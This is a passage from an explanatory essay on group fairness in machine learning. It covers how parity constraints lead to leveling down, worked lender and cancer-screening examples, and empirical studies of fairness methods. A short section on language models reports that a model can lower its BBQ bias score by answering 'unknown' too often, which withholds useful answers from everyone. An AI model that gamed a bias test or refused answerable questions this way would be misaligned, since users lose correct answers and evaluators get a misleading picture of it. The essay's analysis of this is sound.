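The objection to parity depends on the people described as unqualified really being unqualified. Suppose the 30 people in B with scores of 0.3 actually have a 0.6 chance of repaying, because their records understate it. B's 60 highest scorers would then include 39 qualified people, and lending to all 60 would add 18 to the lender's gain. With correct scores, the lender would have accepted the same 60 people without any constraint. Liu and colleagues prove that when an institution underestimates a group's scores, it accepts too few of the group's members, so a fairness constraint helps the group in a wider range of cases. Hardt and colleagues themselves warn that the target variable may be biased. Such bias is a greater problem for equal opportunity than for parity, because only equal opportunity depends on the labels.

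Parity can also be defended morally when the labels are accurate. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, distinguish measurement bias from "life's bias", everything that leads people with the same innate potential to develop different abilities. They take an example from Reuben Binns. If lenders have been more lenient with men who pay late, women's credit records will look worse than those of equally reliable men, which is measurement bias. If women instead find it harder to repay because they are more likely to be single parents, their records are accurate but reflect life's bias. People are not responsible for either bias, so if it is unfair to hold measurement bias against them, it seems unfair to hold life's bias against them too.

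This suggests the rule that an institution should enforce parity if and only if the groups have equal innate potential and the observed difference between them comes from measurement bias or injustice. Hertweck and colleagues find the rule plausible but reject it as a general principle because they have counterexamples to both the "if" and the "only if".

In one example, everyone is by nature equally prone to a severe congenital disorder, but discrimination has forced mothers in one group to live near factories whose pollution makes it more common. A prenatal treatment cures the disorder but causes recurrent migraines, and a perfect test shows who needs it. The inequality is unjust, but equalizing treatment rates would mean leaving a sick child untreated or treating a healthy one, which would harm someone without benefiting anyone.

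In the second case, rescue drones save more lives per flight in a crowded city than in its suburbs. One group lives mostly in the city and the other mostly in the suburbs, though not because of any injustice, and people in the city are ten times as likely to be rescued. Everyone needs rescue equally, so Hertweck and colleagues think fairness calls for more equal chances, although they would balance this against the number of lives saved. They acknowledge this example is less conclusive than the first.

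They conclude that the cause of an inequality does not settle whether parity is right, because that also depends on how the decisions distribute benefits and harms. By that standard, the moral defense of parity is strongest when acceptance helps people whatever their score, as rescue does. It is weaker for loans, because someone in B whom injustice has left with a true repayment probability of 0.3 will probably default and end up worse off. In his post, Hardt also grants that parity is "not unreasonable" in some applications, though he calls the case for it subtle.

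The arguments about biased records and injustice support accepting more people from B, but they don't justify choosing them at random, which ignores what the lender knows about them. If the 30 people scored at 0.3 should have been scored at 0.6, 39 of B's 60 loans go to qualified people when the lender takes the highest scorers first. Under a lottery, only about 26 do, so about 13 more loans go to people who will default. A lottery is reasonable among people with the same score, or when the lender has no useful information about anyone in B and cannot get any.

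The case is harder when bias has distorted the ranking within the group. If people from B's poorest district have the most misleading records, for example, taking the highest scorers first favors the members of B who have suffered least. That is a good reason to correct the scores rather than hold a lottery, which would not use the corrected scores either.

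## Why is harming the better-off group often the cheapest route to equality?

A lender that has to equalize acceptance rates can close the 30-point gap by accepting more people from B, by refusing people in A whom it would otherwise accept, or by doing some of each. Demographic parity allows all three, so a solver that maximizes gain chooses whichever reduces it the least.

### The cheapest people to reclassify

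Both groups have 100 members, so refusing one more person in A or accepting one more in B narrows the gap by one percentage point. The cost to the lender depends on that person's score.

| Change that closes the gap by one point | Cost to the lender |
|---|---|
| Refuse someone in A at 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Accept someone in B at 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Refuse someone in A at 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Accept someone in B at 0.1 | 0.8 |

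Reversing a decision costs twice the distance between the person's score and the threshold of one half, so it costs little for people near the threshold, about whom the lender was nearly indifferent. A solver therefore starts with the people nearest the threshold, in either group, and works outward until it has closed the gap. Here the nearest are the 30 people in A at 0.6. Reversing the decisions about them is exactly enough to close the gap, so the solver stops before it reaches anyone in B.

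| What the lender does | Accepted from A | Accepted from B | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores parity | 60 | 30 | 42 |
| Refuses 30 people in A | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| Refuses 15 in A and accepts 15 more in B | 45 | 45 | 33 |
| Accepts 30 more people in B | 60 | 60 | 30 |

Leveling down costs the lender 6, half as much as leveling up. Of the 30 people the lender refuses as a result, 18 would have repaid. The lender loses only 6 because it also avoids 12 defaults, but those 18 people go without loans they would have repaid. Mittelstadt and colleagues likewise observe that flipping the cases a model is least confident about reduces its performance the least.

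An applicant with a score of 0.6 may reasonably think that what a loan buys is worth the risk to their credit. With the rewards and penalties that Liu and colleagues used, the loan would lower that person's expected credit score by 15 points.

Loosening the constraint means the lender refuses fewer people in A, but it doesn't help B. If the lender may leave a gap of 10 points, it refuses 20 people in A instead of 30. If it only has to meet the four-fifths rule, refusing 23 people in A costs 4.6, which is still cheaper than accepting 18 more in B at a cost of 7.2.

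### Why the best constrained rule uses a threshold for each group

Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that a decision maker who must satisfy either demographic parity or equal false positive rates does best with a separate threshold for each group, though the thresholds differ between the two constraints. Like their unconstrained result, the proof assumes that the gains and losses from a decision are the same whoever receives it. It also assumes that scores cover the whole range from 0 to 1 without gaps, and that no clusters of people share exactly the same score.

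Under parity, the lender accepts the same share of each group. At any acceptance rate, it does best by taking the highest scorers first, so each common rate gives one threshold per group. As the rate rises, the lender reaches people with lower and lower scores, so its gain rises to a single peak and then falls. The best rule that satisfies parity is the pair of thresholds at that peak.

Equal false positive rates require a different argument, because swapping one person for another also changes how many unqualified people the lender accepts. Suppose a rule accepts 8 people scoring 0.3 while refusing 14 people scoring 0.6 in the same group. Each set contains 5.6 unqualified people on average, so accepting the 14 instead of the 8 leaves the false positive rate unchanged. But it raises the expected number of qualified people accepted from 2.4 to 8.4. A similar exchange improves any rule that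 passes over higher scorers in this way, so the best rule must be a threshold.

The theorem does not say which threshold moves, or how far. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, worked that out for a decision maker who maximizes accuracy. For demographic parity, the thresholds are:

A: 1/2 + t / (2 × A's share of the population)

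B: 1/2 − t / (2 × B's share of the population)

Here t starts at zero and increases until the gap is within the tolerance. When the groups are the same size, the two thresholds move equally far in opposite directions. In the lender's case, A's threshold passes 0.6 as B's falls to 0.4. Nobody in B has a score between 0.4 and 0.5, so lowering B's threshold to 0.4 helps no one.

The formula also shows that the lender's example is extreme. If B had people at every score, even a slight lowering of its threshold would admit some of them, so the solution with the smallest loss would always accept someone new from B. How much each group contributes to narrowing the gap would then depend on how many people it has near the threshold. With groups of equal size, if A has three times as many people just above one half as B has just below it, about three quarters of the narrowing comes from refusing people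 in A. These refusals are still leveling down, since the lender could have accepted the new people from B without them.

Changing the fairness method does not avoid the problem. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) studies the best possible trade-offs between a decision maker's gain and a wide range of fairness measures, including cases where the gap only has to shrink. It finds that these trade-offs depend on the population, the measure and what each decision is worth, not on whether a method adjusts the training data, the training process or the final decisions. In one of its examples, a method set different thresholds for the two groups even though it had no access to group membership. Any method that preserves gain well will therefore tend toward the same refusals.

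### When leveling up is cheaper

Small changes to the lender's example can reverse the result. The table compares the cost of closing the whole gap from either side.

| Change to the example | Cost of refusing people in A | Cost of accepting people in B | Cheapest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 12 | Refuse 30 in A |
| B's 30 people at 0.3 are at 0.45 instead | 6 | 3 | Accept 30 in B |
| A is four times as large | 24 | 12 | Accept 30 in B |
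| B is four times as large | 6 | 48 | Refuse 30 in A |
| Scores near the threshold are more spread out | 6 | 12 | Refuse 15 in A and accept 15 in B, for 4.5 |

Changing a group's acceptance rate by one percentage point means changing decisions for more people when the group is larger. With these scores, leveling up reduces the model's performance less than leveling down once A is more than twice as large as B. Parity is therefore more likely to increase acceptances for a disadvantaged group when that group is small, though the extra loans can also lower its average credit score.

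In the last row, A's 30 people at 0.6 become 15 at 0.55 and 15 at 0.65, and B's 30 people at 0.3 become 15 at 0.4 and 15 at 0.2. The solver first refuses the people in A at 0.55, which adds 0.1 expected errors per person. It then accepts the people in B at 0.4, which adds 0.2 per person, less than refusing anyone still accepted in A. Closing the second half of the gap therefore adds twice as many expected errors as closing the first. Zeng and colleagues prove that, in general, the loss from each further reduction in a gap is at least as large as the loss from an equal reduction before it. Changing decisions in both groups can also hurt people in both. Of the 15 people newly accepted from B, 9 will probably default, while 15 people in A lose loans that were worth making. Corbett-Davies and Goel similarly warn that equalizing error rates can harm members of every group.

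All of these costs are calculated from the scores, which is a serious weakness when people impose parity because they distrust the scores. Scores that are biased against B make accepting people in B look more expensive than it is. Suppose again that the 30 people in B with scores of 0.3 really have a 0.6 chance of repaying. Accepting them would raise the lender's gain by 6, but their scores imply a loss of 12, so the solution with the highest estimated gain is to refuse 30 people in A instead.

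### Screening for lung cancer

The lender has an even stronger incentive to level down under equal opportunity, which equalizes recall. It can meet the constraint by refusing about 20 people in A, at a cost of 4.1, or by accepting about 26 more in B, at a cost of 10.5. Part of the reason is that someone just above the threshold is more likely to be qualified than someone just below it, so refusing the first person has a larger effect on the expected number of qualified people accepted than accepting the second does.

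Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of a system that screens patients for lung cancer and misses more cancers among Black patients than among white patients. Equalizing recall first raises it for Black patients, so the system finds cancers it used to miss, and then lowers it for white patients until the two rates match.

These invented numbers show why a solver would take the second step. Each group has 100 cancers, and the system initially finds 61 among Black patients and 85 among white patients. It flags anyone whose probability of cancer is above one half, which minimizes the total number of missed cancers and false alarms.

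| Stage | Found in Black patients | Found in white patients | Total found | Extra errors compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 61 | 85 | 146 | 0 |
| Step 1: flag 20 more Black patients, at 0.45 | 70 | 85 | 155 | 2 |
| Step 2: stop flagging 25 white patients, at 0.6 | 70 | 70 | 140 | 7 |
| Alternative to step 2: flag 50 more Black patients, at 0.3 | 85 | 85 | 170 | 22 |

Step 1 finds 9 more cancers and adds 11 false alarms. Step 2 misses 15 more cancers and avoids 10 false alarms, which spares ten healthy white patients a follow-up appointment but benefits no Black patient. After both steps, the system finds fewer cancers than at the start. The alternative would have found 15 more cancers but added 35 false alarms. A solver that maximizes accuracy does not select it because false alarms and missed cancers lower accuracy equally.

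A hospital would normally give a missed cancer more weight. That would lower the threshold and might lead the system to flag every patient in this example. But other patients would then be close to the new threshold, and no longer flagging them would increase the weighted error least.

### Losses that pay for someone else's gain

If the hospital had no spare appointments, each white patient it stopped flagging in the second step would free an appointment for a Black patient. Mittelstadt and colleagues do not count such transfers of scarce goods as leveling down.

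Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-constrained Fairness*, consider settings such as university admissions, where the number of places is fixed. Once every place is full, a disadvantaged group can gain places only if another group loses some. The researchers argue that deliberately leaving places unused would be a form of leveling down.

If the lender has only 90 loans to give and moves 15 of them from A to B, its total gain falls from 42 to 33. A solver that can leave loans unused will instead give 30 to each group and keep the other 30, because that yields 36. With a limit of 90 loans, the solver will choose the transfer only if the lender must also use all of them.

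Changing the goal to helping the worst-off group as much as possible produces the transfer without requiring equality. Goethals and colleagues prove that when places are limited, pursuing this goal makes the groups equal. Giving any leftover places to the worst-off group helps it, and if another group is still better off, moving places from that group helps too. No further improvement is possible only when every place is filled and the groups are equal. This assumes that receiving a place reduces the harm in question, as it does when the harm is being refused. Under this goal, the lender makes 45 loans in each group.

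In online advertising, some advertisers target only women, which raises the price of showing women any advertisement. A platform can then achieve parity by showing an advertisement to fewer men, which is cheaper than buying more views from women. *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery* (Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2024) found in simulations that enforcing fairness when one group costs more to reach is likely to benefit no group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann's doctoral thesis (2025), reports that fixing the total number of views turned the men's loss into a gain for women.

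It is not always clear whether a total, such as the number of people detained, is fixed. Corbett-Davies and colleagues used data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, and assumed that judges would detain 30 percent of them, the share that COMPAS rated as medium or high risk. A single threshold would detain 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Under parity with the same total, 17 percent of the people detained would be low-risk defendants whom the single threshold would release. An equal number of higher-risk defendants would go free. The researchers estimated that violent crime by released defendants would rise by 9 percent.

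If the share of defendants detained is fixed at 30 percent, the court must detain one more white defendant for each additional Black defendant it releases. But filling a jail doesn't benefit anyone in the way that filling a university benefits students. Without the fixed share, the court could release more Black defendants without detaining more white ones, although that would probably increase crime further. Detaining low-risk white defendants would then harm them without making it possible to release anyone else.

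### What the gap conceals

Mittelstadt and colleagues object to reporting only the gap between groups, because it does not show who was harmed. The lender's gap is zero whether it levels down or up. Reporting accuracy as well makes leveling down look like the better result, because the lender's expected accuracy is 77.5 percent with no constraint, 74.5 percent after leveling down and 71.5 percent after leveling up. A researcher who compares fairness methods by accuracy and gap will therefore prefer leveling down, which refuses 30 people in A and does nothing for B.

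An auditor can tell the two cases apart by comparing each group's rate before and after the change. A's acceptance rate falls from 60 to 30 percent in one case, and B's rises from 30 to 60 percent in the other. An auditor who sees only the final rate of 30 percent in both groups cannot tell whether A's rate was ever higher. In the cancer example, the statement "recall is now equal at 70 percent" would be true, but it would leave out that the system finds 15 fewer cancers among white patients than before.

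*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) uses a test that a method passes only if no group has a higher risk than it had under the original model. The result depends on what counts as risk. If risk means the chance of refusal, the lender passes when it levels up and fails when it levels down. If it means the error rate, the lender fails either way, and giving B more loans does more harm than taking loans away from A. Leveling up raises B's error rate from 22 to 34 percent, because half of the 60 people it accepts from B will default, while leveling down raises A's from 23 to 29 percent.

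## How often do fairness methods level down in practice?

The lender's solver levels down because reversing decisions near the threshold worsens its objective the least. Real fairness methods work with imperfect scores, and many don't adjust thresholds at all, so only experiments can show how often they level down. Useful experiments, which report each group's results before and after the method is applied, are fairly rare. Their findings differ considerably between tabular data (rows of facts about people, like a lender's records) and images.

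### Toolkits and tabular data

Mittelstadt and colleagues tested two of the most widely used toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, with code from the toolkits' tutorials. The code in Fairlearn's quick-start guide trains a decision tree on the Adult data set, a standard collection of census records, to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Fairlearn enforces fairness with the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues.

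The researchers modified this code to equalize three rates between men and women, one per run: the rate of positive predictions, the true positive rate, and the true negative rate, which is the share of people on lower incomes whom the tree classifies correctly. They also raised the maximum number of yes-or-no questions used to classify each person from four to ten. A shallower tree may not distinguish men from women well enough to treat them differently, and enforcing fairness can then raise or lower performance for every group at once.

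In all three runs, the method narrowed the gap by changing predictions for both groups. Women had more positive predictions and true positives but fewer true negatives, and the reverse was true for men. Reweighting in AI Fairness 360, which gives some training records more weight than others to balance the groups, produced the same pattern. Some of that toolkit's other code samples failed to improve fairness even on their own training data.

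So leveling down can happen to someone who follows a tutorial fairly closely. But a few runs on old data sets are weak evidence of how often it happens, and the researchers deliberately chose a decision tree deep enough to treat the groups differently.

In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison, applying eight fairness methods to five data sets on income, reoffending, credit, bank deposits and healthcare needs. With four kinds of model and one protected attribute at a time, this gave 256 combinations of method and task. They repeated each combination 20 times and counted a change only if it was statistically significant.

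| Change after applying the method | Acceptance rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Better-off group's rate fell | 133 of 256 (52%) | 130 of 256 (51%) |
| Better-off group's rate rose | 19 (7%) | 19 (7%) |
| Worse-off group's rate rose | 164 (64%) | 142 (55%) |
| Worse-off group's rate fell | 8 (3%) | 11 (4%) |

Chen and colleagues conclude that methods for tabular data do not level down. They call the pattern "zero-sum" because one group gains as the other loses. The counts support their conclusion in one respect, since the methods almost never lowered acceptance rates for both groups.

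The rest were not zero-sum, though, because nothing fixed the number of favorable predictions. In a follow-up, Chen and colleagues applied MirrorFair, one of the best methods, only to the worse-off groups. Those groups gained, while the better-off groups kept what they had. The overall acceptance rate was only about 0.01 higher than when they applied the method to everyone. Many of the 133 losses were therefore probably unnecessary, which makes them leveling down.

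The methods differed in how much of the equality came from these losses. The table shows average acceptance rates for the three methods that are most used according to a survey cited in the paper. The last column is calculated from those averages.

| Method | Better-off group | Worse-off group | Share of the narrowing that came from the better-off group's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial debiasing | 48.9% → 46.2% | 34.8% → 35.4% | about four fifths |
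| Reweighting | 48.9% → 44.6% | 34.8% → 38.5% | just over half |
| Equalized-odds adjustment of the predictions | 48.9% → 46.5% | 34.8% → 39.2% | about a third |

Adversarial debiasing trains a model so that group membership is as hard as possible to infer from its predictions. On average, it did little to raise the worse-off group's acceptance rate.

Leveling down is clearest when the better-off group loses and the worse-off group gains nothing. Chen and colleagues count the two groups separately, so their figures don't directly show how often this happened. Their counts for each method imply at least 1 and at most 84 such cases among the 256, or between less than 1% and nearly a third.

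Results on tabular data would also have looked worse if the researchers had measured each group's accuracy instead of its acceptance rate. When the lender refuses 15 people in A and accepts 15 more in B, the acceptance rates look like a trade between the groups, but the error rate rises in both, from 23 to 26 percent in A and from 22 to 28 percent in B. Studies of images mostly measure accuracy, so the choice of measure may explain some of the contrast that Chen and colleagues draw between tables and images.

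Fairness methods often lower overall accuracy and similar measures on tabular data. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) tested 17 methods on 8 tasks. Performance fell in 42 to 66 percent of cases, depending on the measure. The methods improved fairness in only 46 percent of cases, and in 25 percent both fairness and performance declined.

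### Face photographs

The evidence on image classifiers is more worrying. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022), Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues tested seven existing fairness methods on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The networks had to recognize 13 attributes, such as smiling or wearing a hat, and the groups were people labeled male in the data set and everyone else. The researchers compared each method with an ordinary network from the same code base.

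All seven methods lowered accuracy for the group on which the network was already less accurate. Six lowered it for both groups, and the seventh raised the other group's accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points. For four methods the losses were small, at most 0.7 points on average for either group, and the paper gives no margins of error for these comparisons. Two of the others caused much larger losses, especially in recall.

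| Network | Accuracy, higher group | Accuracy, lower group | Recall, higher group | Recall, lower group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.5% | 90.1% | 73.9% | 61.3% |
| With a penalty on the recall gap | 94.4% | 87.9% | 56.1% | 52.3% |
| Ordinary network used for comparison with Fair Mixup | 93.9% | 91.4% | 80.9% | 72.9% |
| With Fair Mixup | 90.4% | 86.4% | 47.9% | 44.3% |

The penalty cut the recall gap from 12.5 points to 3.8, which a paper could report as a large gain in fairness, but it did so by lowering recall by 18 points in one group and 9 in the other. Fair Mixup, which trains on blends of images from different groups, more than halved its gap but lowered recall by about 30 points in each group.

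Two methods did better on recall. Reweighting raised it for the group with lower recall and reduced it for the group with higher recall, which is the trade-off people usually expect. A method that trains a separate classifier for each group on top of shared layers raised recall for both groups. The other five methods lowered it for both.

Zietlow and colleagues say the better-performing group loses the most. Their detailed results show this for recall in most cases, but with five of the seven methods, the less accurate group lost more accuracy than the other, which widened the accuracy gap.

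### Why a perfect fit leaves no gap to penalize

Zietlow and colleagues explain these results by dividing each group's error on new images into three parts. Noise (N) is error that no model could avoid, because people disagree about the right label. Bias (B), in its statistical sense, is error from patterns that the model systematically fails to fit. Variance (V) is the extra error that comes from learning from a limited sample. The gap between groups is then:

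gap = |(N_A + B_A + V_A) − (N_B + B_B + V_B)|

For a simple model on tabular data, most of the error comes from noise and bias. Both show up in the training data, so a method that equalizes errors there will probably make them more equal on new cases too.

A large neural network can fit almost every label it trains on. Image data sets also usually give only one label per picture, so no disagreement between labels is visible. Noise and bias are then close to zero in both groups, and what remains is:

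gap ≈ |V_A − V_B|

This gap exists only on new images. The penalty in the table above is the squared difference between the network's mean scores for smiling people in the two groups. If the network gives nearly every smiling face in its training data a score close to 1, both means are close to 1 and the penalty is close to zero. This can happen even if the network recognizes 80 percent of new smiling faces in one group and 60 percent in the other, so minimizing the penalty cannot correct the gap.

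The gaps nevertheless shrank. Since random or constant answers satisfy equal opportunity, damaging a network can bring its recall for different groups closer together. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) gives the example of replacing some of a model's answers with coin tosses. If a hospital replaced half of the answers this way, recalls of 80 and 60 percent for two groups would become 65 and 55 percent. The gap would fall from 20 points to 10, and both groups would be worse off.

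Zietlow and colleagues suggest that a fairness method could do similar damage if its penalty adds noise to training, if synthetic images are unsuitable, or if training stops too early. They did not test which of these was responsible, so the causes are less certain than the losses themselves. The explanation also applies only to criteria that a perfect classifier satisfies, which excludes demographic parity when base rates differ.

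The paper's own method, which adds varied synthetic faces to the training data, raised the less accurate group's accuracy by about 0.2 points. But it lowered that group's recall by 1.6 points and widened the recall gap from 12.5 to 14.3 points. A ranking based only on that gap would place this method well below the penalty that had lowered the same group's recall by 9 points.

Fairness penalties can make small models inefficient too. Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, trained logistic regression, a very simple model, on three samples of US employment data. Adding a fairness penalty produced inefficient models, meaning that another model would have served one sex better without serving the other worse. Their penalty was for individual fairness, which concerns how similar people are treated rather than group averages, so this only shows that a perfect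 fit is not the sole cause of such losses.

### Medical images

Worse performance for every group matters more when the task is diagnosis. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) used two large public collections of chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, mainly to predict "No Finding", meaning that an X-ray shows no disease. They tried three versions of a penalty for violating equalized odds between ethnic groups, gradually increasing its weight.

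With a large enough weight, all three versions achieved equalized odds, but none made the classifier better for any group. Where recall rose, specificity (the true negative rate) fell correspondingly. The AUC (the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) dropped substantially, and the predicted probabilities became less reliable.

Whether a fairness method levels down depends on how researchers choose the final model. Zhang and colleagues picked the settings that gave the highest AUC for the worst-off group. This led them to weak penalties, which barely reduced performance but left gaps between groups. A team that picked the settings with the smallest gap would have chosen a model that was worse for every group.

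A radiologist checked 1,200 reports that an automatic labeler had marked "No Finding" and found the label correct in only 64.1 percent of them. The label was least accurate for patients over 80, for whom the classifiers also performed worst. Part of the gap between age groups may therefore come from wrong labels, which a fairness penalty does not correct.

In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) trained more than 7,000 models on ten medical data sets, including X-rays, brain scans and photographs of skin. They compared ordinary training with ten other methods, some designed for fairness and some for general robustness. None was significantly better than ordinary training on overall AUC, the worst-off group's AUC or the gap between groups. This does not prove that the methods leveled down. One robustness method, SWAD, consistently improved results for all subgroups, though Zong and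 colleagues note that such methods can widen the gap. A hospital that wants better diagnosis for everyone might reasonably accept a wider gap.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 report mixed results. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) tested three combinations of methods on models that outline the heart in MRI scans. All three improved results for Black patients and worsened them for white patients. In *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, a pneumonia detector kept its overall performance while the excess of false alarms among women shrank. But the gap in sensitivity (recall) between men and women widened because men gained more.

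Other studies narrowed gaps without leveling down. *FairGen* (2026) used synthetic images to balance the training data. An ordinary chest X-ray model had an AUC of 0.76 for women and 0.71 for men, and training on the balanced data raised the AUC for men to 0.74. The paper attributes the smaller gap mainly to this improvement rather than to a loss for women. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), training first on synthetic X-rays improved classification in every demographic subgroup. The gap in AUC between the best and worst subgroups shrank from 0.051 to 0.038 on CheXpert but only from 0.110 to 0.104 on MIMIC-CXR. The margins of error overlap in both cases, so the evidence is stronger for the subgroup gains than for the smaller gaps.

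Both successes gave the model more to learn from, whereas a penalty on the gap between groups adds no information about the worse-off group.

### A count across seven image data sets

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* comes closest to measuring frequency directly. It applied 13 methods to seven image data sets, including faces and skin lesions, and classified each result by whether each group did better or worse than under ordinary training. One method could not run on one of the data sets, which leaves 90 cases. Adding up the paper's results on test images gives these totals:

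| Compared with ordinary training | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both groups did better | 29 (32%) |
| The worse-off group did better, the better-off group worse | 9 (10%) |
| Both groups did worse | 39 (43%) |
| The worse-off group did worse, the better-off group better | 13 (14%) |

The familiar trade-off, in which one group gains and the other loses, was the rarest result. Harm to both groups was the most common, even though the researchers tried many settings for each method and preferred any model that improved both groups on a separate set of validation images. They had also tuned the ordinary model carefully, which made it a stronger baseline than those in many earlier papers. The count includes very small changes, and one of the seven data sets contains birds, grouped by background, rather than people.

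GapReg, which directly penalizes the gap between groups, never improved results for both groups. It made both worse on five data sets, and on two it helped one group but hurt the other. On HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images with younger and older patients as the groups, its equalized-odds score rose from 86.8 to 98.2 out of 100. The AUC for the worse-off age group fell from 84.7 to 82.6, and that for the better-off group fell from about 88.8 to 85.6.

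RandAugment, which randomly distorts training images and was not designed for fairness, did best, with a "both better" result on all seven data sets. The paper also presents this as an improvement in fairness, although the gap in accuracy or AUC shrank on only two of the seven. One was Fitzpatrick17k, a set of skin photographs grouped by skin tone, where the worse-off group's AUC rose from 88.4 to 90.2 and the gap fell from 2.9 points to 2.5. On the other five, both groups improved or held steady but the gap grew slightly.

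### Language models

A small gap between groups can be misleading even when nobody has applied a fairness method, as results from models that combine images and text show. The same benchmark tested how well models could tell whether a person's face was visible in a photograph, and compared the results for men and women. LLaVA-1.6 34B had an accuracy gap of 0.7 points, compared with 4.3 for a specially trained network, but it was less accurate for both men and women. CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, scored 98.9 out of 100 on demographic parity, but its accuracy was 33 percent. About a third of the photographs show a face, so a model that labeled every photograph as showing one would get nearly the same result.

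*FairLLaVA* (2026) found something similar in models that describe chest X-rays. Several general-purpose and medical models had small gaps between demographic groups but performed far worse overall than the best models.

A model can score better on bias tests for text by declining to answer. One of the most widely used tests, BBQ, by Parrish and colleagues (2022), asks multiple-choice questions about short scenes involving people from different groups. In half of the questions, the text does not settle the answer and the correct choice is "unknown", while in the other half, extra text settles it. The bias score for the settled questions excludes "unknown" answers and compares how often the remaining answers agree and disagree with a stereotype.

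Suppose a model answers 100 settled questions, and the correct answer matches a stereotype in 50 of them. It answers "unknown" to 20 of those and 20 of the others, and gets the rest right. Its 60 definite answers are split evenly between those that match a stereotype and those that don't, so its bias score is zero, but its accuracy is only 60 percent. Like the lender who refuses everybody, the model treats the groups equally by withholding something useful from all of them.

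Reporting accuracy separately for questions whose answer is "unknown" and questions that the text settles can reveal whether a model answers "unknown" too often. According to OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), GPT-4o was right on 97 percent of the first kind but only 72 percent of the second, while o1-preview was right on 63 percent and 94 percent. Judged only on the first kind, GPT-4o would look far better than o1-preview. A model can also get a settled question wrong by naming the wrong person, so not every such error is an unnecessary "unknown".

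In other cases the model answers but treats groups alike when it should distinguish between them. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, give the example of the US military draft, which applies only to men, so a model that gives the same answer about both sexes is wrong. They wrote roughly 16,000 questions covering eight situations, some with factual answers and others that depend on values, and tested ten models. They found that existing ways of reducing bias can make models worse at recognizing relevant differences. The results on the value-based questions are more open to dispute than those on the factual ones, because they depend on a judgment about which differences matter.

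### Why there is no single rate

The available counts measure different things, so their average would have no clear meaning. Zietlow and colleagues count methods on one data set, and the seven-data-set benchmark counts any decline, however small. Chen and colleagues count only statistically significant changes, and they measure acceptance instead of accuracy.

Most other papers can't be used to count cases of leveling down. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, a systematic review, found that every study it included assessed group fairness, typically by comparing performance between groups. Such a comparison can show that a gap shrank without showing which group's performance changed. It can also miss differences in how well the worst-off group does. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026)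 compared six ways of handling bias in chest X-ray models and found no significant difference in how widely results varied between subgroups, but the AUC for the worst-off subgroup did differ significantly.

Nearly all the evidence also comes from public data sets that researchers reuse because they contain clear disparities. Deployed systems may behave differently, and outsiders rarely get to test them. One exception is Meta's ad system, where *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that a fairness intervention reduced people's exposure to the ads it was meant to distribute fairly.

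For tabular data, a fairness method will probably lower the better-off group's acceptance rate about half the time, usually while raising the other group's. For image classifiers, accuracy falls for both groups often enough that a team should assume it has happened until the results for each group show otherwise. For language models, nobody has published a comparable count.

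## When does a fairness constraint reward mistakes within a group?

A lender that levels down by refusing the 30 people in group A who score 0.6 still accepts only people with higher scores. Some constraints cannot be met by accepting people in order of score, and others can be met more profitably by passing over a group's best members. This is called cherry-picking, and a constraint can lead a solver to do it even when the solver's scores are accurate.

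Favier and Calders state their definition formally for any two people x and x′ in the same group. A classifier does not cherry-pick if:

whenever P(Y = 1 | x) < P(Y = 1 | x′), P(x′ refused | x accepted) = 0

Without cherry-picking, accepting the less qualified of two people in a group means also accepting the more qualified one. The definition applies only within groups, so it allows a separate threshold for each group. It also doesn't restrict choices between people with equal probabilities, so a lender that has to refuse 15 of the 30 people at 0.6 can draw lots.

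One example is a university whose admissions model is less precise for men than for women, so a larger share of the men it admits drop out. The law requires similar precision for both groups. The university won't raise the men's precision, because that would mean rejecting men who might do well, so it has to lower the women's. Suppose that 75 percent of the admitted men would finish, and that 90 of the 100 admitted women would. The university could lower its threshold for women and admit 100 more, each with a 0.6 chance of finishing. Of these, 60 would finish, which would bring the women's precision down to 75 percent. The university could reach the same precision by admitting 20 women who are certain to drop out, and its overworked staff prefer this because it adds fewer students.

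### Why equalized odds can require a lottery

A ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows what a score can achieve within one group. Each threshold produces a false positive rate, plotted on the horizontal axis, and a true positive rate, plotted on the vertical axis. As the threshold falls, the point moves from 0 percent on both axes, where the lender accepts nobody, to 100 percent on both. A more informative score has a curve closer to the top left corner. These are the points for the lender with 200 applicants:

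| Lowest score accepted | A: false positive rate | A: true positive rate | B: false positive rate | B: true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6% | 51% | 2% | 26% |
| 0.6 | 32% | 85% | 14% | 62% |
| 0.3 | 62% | 96% | 45% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

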